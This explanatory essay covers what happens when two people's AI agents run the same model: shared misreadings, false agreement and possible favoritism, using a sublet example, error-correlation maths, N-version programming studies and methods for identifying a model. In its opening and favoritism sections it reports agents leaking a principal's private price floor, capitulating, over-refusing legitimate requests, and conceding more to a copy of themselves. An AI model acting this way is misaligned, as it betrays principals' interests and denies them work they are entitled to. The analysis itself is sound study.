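# Shared errors and favoritism when two people's AI agents run the same model

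## Two people, two agents and one model

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out tasks for someone, such as writing messages, searching the web, making bookings and spending money. The person or organization it acts for is its principal. Agents for different principals have begun to deal with one another, and sometimes both run the same language model. When they do, they may misunderstand the same things, in which case each will confirm the other's mistake. They may also treat each other more generously than they would treat agents running other models, to a principal's detriment.

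### Agents that act for someone

Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, describe an arrangement between a principal, an agent and a counterparty. The principal briefs the agent in a separate channel that the counterparty never sees, giving it private facts such as the lowest price it may accept. The agent then talks to the counterparty, whose interests may conflict with the principal's. An ordinary chatbot helps the person who is typing, but an agent that does the same in a negotiation helps the counterparty instead of its principal. In one example, a woman selling a used car tells her agent not to reveal that she would take $12,000. When the buyer asks for the lowest price she would accept, the agent tells him. He then offers $11,500, and the agent accepts, remarking that she seems keen to sell.

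Li and Shi built a test of 75 such situations. Li works at Pine AI, which sells agents of this kind. On the test's core items, nine of 13 models failed their principals in fewer than one case in five. Three others failed in more than half, mostly by refusing even their own principal's legitimate requests rather than by giving secrets away.

The agents in Li and Shi's account mostly deal with people. Pine AI's agent disputes bills over the phone, and Google's "Ask for Me" calls small businesses to ask about prices. If a second agent with its own principal and briefing takes the other person's place, nobody reads the messages as they pass. Some products already work this way. According to Constantin (2026), in *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants*, the startup Instinct has a personal agent that books trips and orders groceries, and its users' agents can talk to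 one another to coordinate plans and exchange files. Hylak (2026), in *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, quotes a post about a user who had his Instinct ask his sister's for her Netflix code. Another user had hers contact her boyfriend's to plan a surprise.

Businesses are also preparing for agents to deal with each other. Personal Agent Protocol's *An open protocol for every company and every personal agent* sets out a standard for how a customer's agent can deal with a company's agent. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side, before it launches its own bargaining agents. Such dealings are probably still rare. Agent2Agent, a general standard for messages between agents, has existed since 2025. Each agent publishes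 a card that describes what it is useful for, and other agents send it messages. Dougherty (2026), in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)*, finds that few people use the standard and that most work involving several agents still happens on a single machine.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the best source for a detailed picture of agents trading with no person negotiating on either side. The company gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each interview supplied the instructions for that employee's agent. The agents then posted listings on the office's Slack, haggled and closed deals without asking the employees for approval (Anthropic notes that it does not recommend this for real deployments). Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, but only one run counted. In that run the agents struck 186 deals worth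 just over $4,000, and the employees then met and exchanged the goods. In two of the runs, including the one that counted, every agent ran Claude Opus 4.5.

### What two copies share

Every pair in those two runs was a same-model pair, meaning two agents that run the same language model but have different principals and instructions. Because both agents use the same weights, the numbers set by training, they share whatever training produced in the model, including its blind spots. They also share its default interpretations, which are the meanings the model gives a word or an instruction when nothing else in its input suggests another.

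The two agents have different instructions, private facts and past conversations, which can make them sound nothing alike. In Anthropic's experiment, one employee asked for an agent that bargained like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent did so. Another wanted his agent to be nice to his coworkers, and a third told his to lowball. But people rarely think to define ordinary words in their instructions, and both agents fall back on the same defaults for anything the instructions don't specify.

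Random sampling also makes the copies differ, though less than one might hope. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations and software draws one at random, so the same question can get different answers. If a model settles on one reading of a phrase 95 percent of the time, two copies that draw separately will both settle on it about 90 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.95) and differ in roughly one conversation in ten.

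Two agents of the same brand may not run the same model. OpenAI's personal agents, Dots, launched in September 2026 on a single model, GPT-6 Astra (Keverenge 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Meta's agent Muse, which negotiates and buys for its users, runs on the company's Muse Spark model (Foroudian 2026, *Meta Muse*). Two people who both use Dots, or both use Muse, would therefore probably have agents running the same model. Instinct is a less certain case. It combines several off-the-shelf models, according to a newsletter summarized in ClawBeat's *Two new AI assistants have Silicon Valley buzzing* (2026), so two of its agents might use different ones for the same job. In the other two runs of Project Deal, some agents ran Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than Opus from the same developer. An Opus agent facing a Haiku agent is an intermediate case, since the two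 models belong to one family but the agents are not a same-model pair.

### The sublet

In an invented example, Ana wants to sublet her flat and Ben wants to rent it. Each has an agent negotiate the terms, and both agents run the same model. Ana's instructions include the words "rent due biweekly", which her agent copies into its offer. "Biweekly" can mean every two weeks or twice a week. Ana means twice a week, because her last subtenant fell behind and she now wants small, frequent payments. Both agents take it to mean every two weeks, and neither asks. Ben's agent confirms the terms and schedules a payment for every second Friday, and Ana's agent tells her they have a deal. Ana notices a problem a few days after Ben moves in, when the second payment doesn't arrive.

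This is a shared misreading, because both agents misinterpreted the same term in the same way. It also produced a false agreement, since both accepted the wrong answer and didn't disagree in a way that would have revealed the error. Ana could read the whole exchange afterwards and find no message that looks odd.

Running a different model in Ben's agent might not have prevented the misunderstanding. Many other models, and many people, would also have guessed "every two weeks", and a second reader helps only if it sometimes reads differently from the first. Even a more capable model could not have worked out Ana's meaning from the word alone. Someone had to ask, and an agent might not do so. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that an agent that receives an ambiguous message may, unlike a person, make up the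 missing details.

In their own example of a misunderstanding, two agents understand the same word differently. After a power cut, an agent that manages the grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is out of immediate danger but still fragile. An agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean repaired and tells residents to use power as normal, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout. Ana's and Ben's agents, by contrast, understood each other, and the misunderstanding was between the two of them and Ana.

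### Mistakes and favors are separate questions

The agents in the sublet can make the same mistake without favoring each other. Ben's agent may have fought over every other term, negotiated a lower rent and refused to pay a deposit, and still have read "biweekly" as Ana's agent did. Neither agent needs any sign that the other is a copy, because each misreads the word on its own.

In a second version of the story, Ana writes "twice a week, on Mondays and Thursdays", and both agents understand her. She would accept €900 a month, and Ben has authorized up to €1,100. Ben's agent would have settled at €950 with an agent running a different model, but it settles at €1,050 with its copy, so Ben pays €100 a month more. The favoritism could equally have benefited Ben.

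Evidence for one of these effects is therefore not evidence for the other. Researchers have reported self-preference, in which a model rates its own output above equally good output from others, but this doesn't show that an agent would concede on rent to a copy of itself. A general tendency to concede can also look like favoritism. One of the failures that Li and Shi test for is capitulation, where an agent gives up its principal's position under pressure from the other side. Such an agent would concede to its copy and to everyone else. Evidence of favoritism would have to show that an agent concedes more to its copy than to other models when the briefing and stakes are the same.

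A sale in Anthropic's market shows why the comparison matters. One employee had told her agent that it could buy itself a present for under $5. The agent offered $3 for nineteen ping-pong balls and mentioned that it was Claude, and the seller's agent expressed delight that they would go to "a fellow Claude". A single sale cannot show whether this apparent favoritism was real, because the seller's agent might have responded just as warmly to $3 from any buyer.

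### From hiring algorithms to groups of agents

People worried about shared mistakes before AI agents existed. Writers on computer security had long borrowed the idea of monoculture from farming, where a single pathogen can attack a whole crop, and others later applied it to the algorithms that screen people for jobs and loans. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. People already feared that such an algorithm would fail everyone at once when conditions changed, but Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

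In their model two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They go in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate on its list. A firm can draw up its own list or use a vendor's, which is somewhat more accurate but identical for every customer. If both use the vendor's list, the first firm hires the top name and the second gets the runner-up. A second firm with its own list would have taken a fresh look at the candidates. Whenever its favorite was not the person the first firm had just hired, it would have got its favorite. For two equally accurate lists, the average gain from that fresh look is

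E[(π₁ − π₂) · 1{π₁ ≠ σ₁}]

where π₁ and π₂ are the values of the first and second candidates on the second firm's own list, σ₁ is the value of the first candidate on the other list, and the last factor is 1 when the two lists disagree about who comes first and 0 when they agree. Under several standard assumptions about how rankings go wrong, this quantity is positive. A second condition matters as well: the firm that hires second does better when the first firm chooses less accurately, because more good candidates are left. Where both conditions hold, Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that there is always some vendor's list, better than the firms' own, that each firm should use whatever the other does, although the two hires would be better overall if neither firm used it.

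The loss can be small. It is about 4 percent in one of their examples, which has three candidates, and it disappears under one well-known model of ranking errors. With fifteen candidates and a particular kind of noise, a firm does better to use its competitor's list. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), a later analysis of a hiring market with shared advice, derives a tight limit on the damage and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. None of these figures applies to Ana and Ben, because their agents are not competing for the same candidate. The value of a fresh look does carry over, and Ana loses it when Ben's agent reads her offer exactly as her own agent did.

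Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extended the idea from identical systems to systems that share parts, such as training data or an underlying model. They were concerned about applicants whom every employer rejects. To measure the problem, they divided how often all the systems fail the same person by how often that would happen if their failures were unrelated. For example, two systems that each fail 10 percent of people would both fail the same person 1 percent of the time if their failures were unrelated. If they do so 4 percent of the time, the ratio is 4.

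Sharing training data reliably raised this ratio in their experiments. Sharing an underlying model had mixed effects, which surprised them, and the effect depended largely on how developers adapted the model to its task. Training only a small added layer on top of a frozen model consistently produced more uniform failures than retraining the model itself. Two agents that differ only in their instructions run the same unchanged model, so this pattern suggests their failures would overlap considerably. That is a guess based on image classifiers and a 2019 language model, and it needs testing on agents.

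Reid and colleagues at Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, applied the argument to agents. They call it "monoculture collapse" when an organization relies on several agents for safety and all of them fail on the same input. They imagine five fraud-detection agents, all variants of one model, that miss a new scheme because the model misclassifies a certain turn of phrase. The system then reports high confidence because all five agree. They distinguish this from conformity, where one agent persuades the others to accept an error, because agents in a monoculture can make the same error without communicating. The institute's later explainer, *Scaling Sameness*, describes the danger to a supervisor: "systemic failure presents as successful corroboration." It also concedes that in mid-2025 the concern was largely theoretical, though studies have since found that models' errors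 are correlated.

Reid and colleagues analyzed only agents inside a single organization and left business partnerships and competitive markets to future work. Their analysis doesn't cover Ana and Ben, whose position is in some ways worse than a company's. A company that worries about monoculture can move some of its agents to another model, but Ana has no say over which model Ben uses and may not know what it is. A company also knows that it is relying on its agents to check each other, whereas Ana never arranged for a check. A human tenant would have provided one anyway, because he would have had his own money at stake and might well have asked what "biweekly" meant.

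## What agreement between two agents is worth when their errors are shared

When Ben's agent confirmed the terms of the sublet, Ana had some reason to feel reassured, because a second agent had read her offer without objecting. How reassured she should have been depends on how often each agent misreads a message and whether they tend to misread the same ones.

### The chance that both agents are wrong

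Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the arithmetic for two language models that separately judge whether a claim is true. It carries over to two agents reading the same message. Let E₁ be 1 when Ana's agent misreads the message and 0 when it doesn't, let E₂ be the same for Ben's agent, and let p₁ and p₂ be their error rates. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both agents are wrong, so its average over many messages is the chance of a joint error. If the errors were unrelated, that average would be p₁p₂. The excess over p₁p₂ is the covariance of E₁ and E₂, and dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the error correlation, ρ. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so

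P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

This is true of any two readers, whatever causes their errors. The correlation between their errors is 0 when knowing that one reader erred doesn't help predict whether the other did, and 1 when they err on exactly the same messages.

The two agents cannot both be wrong more often than the better one is, so their joint error rate is at most min(p₁, p₂). Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two readers that err 10 and 5 percent of the time. Their joint error rate is 0.5 percent if their errors are independent and 5 percent if the other reader is also wrong whenever the better one is, a tenfold difference with no change in either reader's accuracy. With those error rates, the correlation between their errors, ρ, cannot exceed about 0.69, so a correlation that looks moderate may already be the highest possible. Two copies of one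 model are likely to have similar error rates, so their ρ could approach 1.

A joint error is a false agreement only if both agents settle on the same wrong reading. In Gorbett and colleagues' setting they always do, because a true-or-false claim has only one wrong answer. Other messages can be misread in more than one way. If Ana asks for the deposit "by the end of the week" and means Sunday, one agent might assume Friday and the other Saturday. Both are wrong, but they disagree, and someone may notice. For messages like this, the formula gives only an upper limit on false agreement.

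The disagreement also has to be noticed. Two agents can both use the word "biweekly" but understand it differently, and nobody will know until one of them lists the payment dates. The figures below apply only when one of them does.

### The sublet in numbers

"Biweekly" has two meanings, so two agents that both misread it will agree on the same wrong one. Suppose each agent misreads such terms 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong 6.4 percent of the time (0.01 + 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3). The 0.6 is only for illustration, though Gorbett and colleagues found average correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.4 even between different models.

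| Error correlation (ρ) | Both right | One wrong | Both wrong | Chance that an agreed reading is wrong | Share of one agent's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 18% | 1% | 1.2% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 83.7% | 12.6% | 3.7% | 4.2% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 86.4% | 7.2% | 6.4% | 6.9% | 36% |
| 1 | 90% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

Before Ana hears from Ben's agent, there is a 10 percent chance that her own agent has misread her. Once the agents agree, the chance that they are wrong is 1/(81 + 1), or 1.2 percent, if their errors are independent, and 6.4/(86.4 + 6.4), or 6.9 percent, if ρ is 0.6. If she assumes independence when ρ is 0.6, she will think the agreement has cut her risk by about seven-eighths, when it has cut it by less than a third. Ben's agent repeats 64 percent of her agent's errors, so checking with it exposes only the other 36 percent.

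Over a thousand such deals, agents with independent errors would have 180 visible misunderstandings and 10 silent ones. Agents with errors correlated at ρ = 0.6 would have 72 visible and 64 silent. Each agent is as error-prone as before, but the correlated pair agrees 93 percent of the time rather than 82 percent, so someone who compared agents by how smoothly their negotiations ran would prefer that pair.

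Improving the agents' accuracy reduces joint errors by a smaller proportion when their errors are correlated. If both error rates fall from 10 to 5 percent, the joint error rate of independent agents falls by three quarters, from 1 to 0.25 percent. At ρ = 0.6 it falls by only about half, from 6.4 to 3.1 percent.

A record of the agents' agreement cannot show how many of the agreed readings were wrong. Gorbett and colleagues prove this for pairs of opposite claims. If the other claim in a pair had been the true one, every answer would look the same, but a correct agreement would have been a shared error. They also offer a partial test, in which each model judges a claim and its opposite separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, even if nobody knows which. In their example, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of those ten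 they also accept the true claim, so the test detects these errors but misses the other four. Ana's and Ben's agents would pass this test because each consistently takes "biweekly" to mean every two weeks.

### When shared errors help

Correlation has an advantage too. The chance that at least one agent is wrong falls from 19 percent to 13.6 percent, because errors that would have occurred in separate deals now fall in the same ones. Whether this is worth having depends on what each outcome costs. Let c₁ be the cost when only Ana's agent is wrong, c₂ the cost when only Ben's is, c₁₂ the cost when both are, and q the chance that both are. The expected cost is

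c₁(p₁ − q) + c₂(p₂ − q) + c₁₂q = c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + (c₁₂ − c₁ − c₂)q

Correlation raises q, the probability that both agents err, without changing their individual error rates, p₁ and p₂. It therefore increases expected harm when a joint error does more harm than the two separate errors combined, and reduces it when a joint error does less.

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, prove a general version for any number of beliefs about teammates. In their terms, damage overlaps when an extra wrong belief does less harm if others are already wrong, and compounds when it does more. Their theorem requires errors that are positively associated, a strict form of positive correlation. If damage overlaps, a team with such errors does at least as well on average as an equally accurate team whose errors are independent. If damage compounds, the team with associated errors does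 no better on average and usually does worse. In their example, two beliefs are each wrong 20 percent of the time. A task that fails when either belief is wrong fails 36 percent of the time if the errors are independent and 20 percent if they always coincide. A task that fails only when both are wrong fails 4 percent of the time if the errors are independent and 20 percent if they always coincide.

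The rent is a case of compounding damage, since one correct reading would have exposed the problem. If a visible misunderstanding costs Ana €5 of her time and a silent one costs her €200, her expected loss per deal is €2.90 with independent errors and €13.16 at ρ = 0.6. Ben's losses have to be calculated separately, because he may be content to pay every two weeks, in which case an arrangement that is bad for Ana can cost him almost nothing.

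Correlated errors help when Ben collects the keys, however, because he and Ana mainly need to turn up on the same day. Suppose Ana offers to hand them over "next Friday" and each agent puts a date in its principal's calendar. If the agents pick different Fridays, Ben waits outside a locked door, but if both pick the wrong one, he and Ana will probably still meet, a week early. At the same error rates, correlation cuts the chance of a missed meeting from 18 percent to 7.2 percent.

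Beaumaster and Schrater tested their theorem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and depend on hints. They gave each player a hidden convention for hints, which teammates had to infer, and planted wrong beliefs about these conventions. In some games each teammate erred separately, and in others all of them held the same wrong belief about a player. When a team could survive at least one fatal mistake, sharing errors lost it 17 to 35 percent of the benefit of correct beliefs in all 16 settings, because no teammate was left who understood the player and could save the important cards.

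They had also predicted that sharing would help teams with only one life, because a single misread hint can end such a game. It didn't, because the loss of redundancy canceled out the gain from fewer fatal misreadings. Real deals may also mix the two effects, so people can't always tell from the terms which is larger.

The same experiments show why a model's accuracy is a poor guide on its own. With five lives, acting on beliefs about teammates helped once those beliefs were right 62 percent of the time if errors were independent, but they had to be right more than 73 percent of the time if everyone shared the errors. At any accuracy between those figures, acting on the beliefs helped a team with independent errors and hurt a team with shared ones. These were cooperative games with one score for the whole team, and Ana and Ben have no such common score, but a principal who has seen only an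 accuracy figure likewise can't tell whether acting on such beliefs will help.

### How many readers a second agent is worth

The effective number of readers makes this loss easier to picture. If n independent readers each err with probability p, all of them are wrong with probability pⁿ. Beaumaster and Schrater turn this around and ask how many independent readers of the same accuracy would all be wrong as rarely as the actual group:

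effective number = ln P(all wrong) / ln p

For the sublet this is ln 0.064 / ln 0.1, or about 1.19, so Ben's agent adds about a fifth of an independent reader. Even at ρ = 0.3 the pair is worth only 1.43 readers. Beaumaster and Schrater measured similar values, with three copies of one model worth between 1.1 and 1.7 independent readers.

They explain the loss by supposing that the model has a different chance p_t of getting each item wrong. Copies that see the same evidence answer independently, so n copies all err on an item with probability p_tⁿ, and the joint error rate is the average of p_tⁿ over all items. The effective number equals n only if every item is equally hard. It drops to 1 if the model always gets some items wrong and always gets the rest right.

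The sublet figures could arise this way. Suppose about 16 percent of messages are tricky, and the model misreads those 64 percent of the time and never misreads the others. A single agent is then wrong 10 percent of the time, and two are wrong together 6.4 percent of the time, although neither influences the other. Asking more copies would not help Ana, because a majority of three copies would be wrong on 70 percent of tricky messages and therefore on 11 percent of all messages, slightly more than a single copy.

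Improving a model can make a second copy less useful. Suppose a model always misreads 3 percent of messages and is unsure about another 14 percent, which it gets wrong half the time. It errs on 10 percent of messages, and two copies err together on 6.5 percent. If its developer fixes everything it is unsure about, both rates drop to 3 percent. Ana is better off with the improved model, but she now learns nothing from another copy's confirmation.

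### Why separately made readers fail together

None of this requires the readers to be copies. Engineers met the problem decades ago in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and the versions run side by side. The Airbus A310's flap and slat system ran two programs, compared their outputs continuously, and disconnected if they differed by too much. Some engineers also proposed testing software by running two versions and treating any output they agreed on as correct. These methods all relied on separately written programs failing independently.

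In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could use any reference books but were not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a reference program they had good reason to trust.

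Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. Yet two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two of the tests, eight programs failed together. A shared education doesn't seem to explain the shared failures, since the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analyzed all turned up at both universities. Four students, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers.

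Knight and Leveson counted a joint failure whenever two programs were wrong on the same test, even if their wrong outputs differed, so their count of 1,255 joint failures overstates the number of false agreements. They also warned that the result might not extend to other programs. Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misstating it.

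The case against independence doesn't rest on that one experiment. A year earlier Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown why even perfectly separate work should lead to shared failures. They let θ(x) be the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. Two programmers picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

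P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Assuming independence leaves out the variance in difficulty across inputs. That variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. They compared the situation to tossing two coins that each land tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26 percent of the time rather than 25. The extra percentage point arises because both coins are tossed under the same condition, even though neither affects the other.

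Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain this result in *Modelling software design diversity*. The two programs fail independently on any particular input. But if someone sees one program fail on an unknown input, that input is probably hard, so they should expect the other program to be more likely to fail on it too. The chance that the second fails, given that the first has, is the average failure rate plus the variance of θ divided by that average. With the sublet's figures this is 0.1 + 0.054/0.1, the same 64 percent as before. The paper also gives a small example with five inputs, four possible programs and an average failure rate of 0.58 percent. Two programs fail together 0.37 percent of the time, about 110 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

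This theory arguably suits copies of a language model better than it suits programmers, because two agents that run one model and read identical text are separate draws from the same distribution. Ana's and Ben's agents have different instructions, though, so a message might be hard for one and easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) covers such cases by giving each method of development its own pattern of difficulty. The covariance between the two patterns then replaces the variance. If whatever is hard for one method is easy for the other, the covariance is negative and joint failures are rarer than they would be if failures were independent. Different instructions could have this effect on two agents running the same model only if they changed which messages are hard for the model.

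Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation number could describe shared errors, since the chance of a shared error varies from one input to the next. For two agents, ρ and their individual error rates do determine the average rate of joint errors. But an average over routine messages may greatly understate the chance that both agents misread the one ambiguous clause that decides a deal.

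A second version still has some value when failures are correlated. Littlewood and colleagues report that when Knight and Leveson's programs voted in threes, the average trio was about ten times as reliable as the average single program, although some trios were worse than some single programs.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 23 AI models that each wrote the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed in a million more. The other 21 had 429 joint failures, when only 115 would be expected if their errors were independent. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains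 them.

Voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the 387 comes from a single program that failed 10,469 times, so much of the drop comes from two sound partners outvoting that program. The worst trios still failed 419 times, because two of their three members were wrong on the same inputs. Ana and Ben have only two agents and no vote, so they depend entirely on disagreement between the agents to reveal an error.

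The specification may cause some of the shared errors, because every version starts from the same one. Knight and Leveson did not think theirs was at fault, but Ron and colleagues traced a few of the failures to its ambiguity about angles. Shape of Code notes that people often raise this possibility and that no published study seems to have tested it. In the sublet, Ana's offer corresponds to the specification.

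People also share errors. Beaumaster and Schrater found that three people judging the same item were all wrong far more often than they would be if their errors were independent. The rate was 39 times as high for labels on small photographs, and 2.7 times as high for both emotions in video clips and forecasts of world events. The forecasting data also suggest that communication increases shared errors. Forecasters who had received the same training were no more likely to err together than those trained differently, but teammates who could see each other's forecasts erred together about 15 percent more often than people on different teams. Those teams may not have been formed at random, so something other than communication could explain the difference.

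A high ρ between two copies of a model therefore comes partly from messages that would mislead almost anyone and partly from the model's own tendencies. Only the second part would disappear if Ben switched to a different model. If ρ were 0.6 between copies and 0.5 between equally accurate agents running different models, the switch would reduce joint errors only from 6.4 percent to 5.5 percent.

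## Finding out whether both agents run the same model

Ana doesn't know which model Ben's agent runs. If it runs the same model as hers, she can expect the two agents' errors to be somewhat more correlated than if it runs a different one. She can try to find out in several ways, but none is reliable.

Two agents' models can also be the same to different degrees. The closest match is when both agents run the same version of a model. Their products may still have different names, since many companies build agents on a model they rent from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A fine-tuned derivative is an existing model that somebody has trained further, often for a narrow task, and it keeps most of what it had learned. Members of one family, such as Opus and Haiku, may have entirely separate weights. Models are more loosely related through distillation, in which a developer trains a new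 model on an existing model's outputs. The new model picks up some of the existing model's behavior but none of its weights.

Two agents can even run the same model for one message and different models for the next. *Multi-Model Agent Registration* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, argues that a fixed description cannot accurately represent agents that use several models.

### How likely a match is

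If two people choose their agents independently, the chance that both end up with a particular model is the square of its share of users. Adding up over all models gives

P(same model) = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares. With invented shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the chance is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 30 percent. That is an average over all users. If Ana knows her own model, the chance that Ben has it too is simply that model's share, which is 40 percent for the most popular one and 10 percent for the least.

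The result depends on what counts as one model. If the two least popular are the same model sold under two brands, the shares become 40, 30 and 30 percent and the chance of a match rises to 34 percent. If instead a quarter of the most popular model's users still use an older version, the chance that two people share a version falls to 24 percent.

Companies' account numbers don't show each agent's real share of use. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts for Meta's agent Muse in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). But only about a quarter of the people who created a Muse use it every day, according to Сизов's *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (2026). Calculating Muse's share would also require comparable figures for every rival.

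People who deal with each other may not choose their agents independently. Couples and colleagues recommend apps to one another, and Instinct lets its users' agents talk to each other, so matches are probably more common than the formula suggests. Two people who both use Muse might still have different versions, because Meta plans to charge for its most advanced models.

### Asking the other side

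Ana could ask Ben, but he may not know, because personal agents have their own brand names and the company behind one can change the model without telling him. He might also prefer not to say, and if he did answer, she couldn't verify it.

A truthful answer about which model each agent runs can still mislead, because models with different names from different companies can make nearly the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers that 71 models on a public leaderboard gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from a company called Writer, were both wrong on about 22 percent of the questions, or some 3,100. They gave the same wrong answer on all but about four of those, a match of 99.87 percent. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third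 of the time. A Llama model that handles images and the text-only Llama model it appears to build on agreed less often, on 97 percent of the questions both got wrong.

Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the Google and Writer models are related. One may be a version of the other, or the leaderboard may have recorded one model's answers twice. Either way, a principal who knew that one agent ran a Google model and the other a Writer model would have had no reason to suspect a match.

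Agents could also state their models when they connect, but the Agent2Agent standard doesn't require it. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists what an agent's card must contain: a name, a description, a version, the agent's skills and technical details for exchanging messages. The card may also name the provider. It has no field for the model, and the version number is the agent's own. The omission seems deliberate, since the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, assumes in its guide to the standard that the other agent won't reveal its tools, memory or model. If both cards name the same provider, the agents probably run models of the same family, but Ana can learn little from cards that name different providers.

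Developers can add a model field themselves. Google's *A2A Extensions* cites Twilio, a communications company, which extended the standard so that agents could announce how quickly they respond. *ERC-8004 Extension*, a forum proposal for a separate Ethereum blockchain standard, would let agents publish claims about their models and link them to proofs. Both approaches work only if the other side chooses to take part. An Agent2Agent card can also carry a digital signature, as Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* shows, but the signature only proves who issued the card, and the issuer can sign a false statement.

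### Identifying a model from its text

The way Ben's agent writes may reveal which model it runs. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected about 10,000 responses from each of five chat models of 2024 and trained a classifier to tell them apart. It identified the right model for 97.1 percent of new responses, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Much of the signal is in word choice, since accuracy was still 88.9 percent when they shuffled the words of each response. Accuracy was 91.4 percent when they had another model paraphrase the responses.

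The classifier had trained on the same models it was identifying, but developers keep releasing new ones. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy drops on versions a method hasn't trained on. They adapted a language model separately to the writing of each of five model families, then attributed each text to the family whose adapted copy assigned it the highest probability. On texts of roughly 90 to 220 words, the method named the right family 99.7 percent of the time for versions it had trained on and 84.3 percent for versions it hadn't. Accuracy fell to 74.3 percent when the kind of text was new as well. Personas did little to disguise familiar versions. The method was still right 98 percent of the time when the instructions included a persona and the kind of text was new, so Claude would probably still have been recognizable as the exasperated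 cowboy in Anthropic's market.

General-purpose models can now do much of this without special training. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. They saw one text at a time and had no list of candidates. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, named the right developer for 99.8 percent of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 35 percent of texts from the other eight developers. It named the exact model for just 11 percent of all texts, and for only one of the 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. The strongest models usually named an older model from the same developer instead.

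Text can therefore often reveal a model's developer, but Ana needs to know the version to tell whether both agents run the same model. Trained classifiers also struggle to distinguish closely related models. Among four sizes of one Qwen model, Sun and colleagues' classifier was right 59.8 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

Similar writing isn't proof of a shared model either. Fable 5.2 and two other models attributed at least 89 percent of texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude, although the Chinese companies Moonshot and Zhipu make those models. Desai and colleagues think distillation (training on Claude's outputs) may explain this, and Anthropic has accused both companies of distilling Claude. Sun and colleagues produced a similar effect by training two unrelated models on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5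 to 59.8 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

They also produced the opposite effect by training one Qwen model on responses from Llama and, separately, on responses from Gemma. A classifier could tell the two resulting models apart 98.9 percent of the time, although both started from the same weights. Ana might therefore conclude that two derivatives of one model are unrelated, or that two unrelated models are the same. None of these experiments measured whether models that write alike also misread the same messages.

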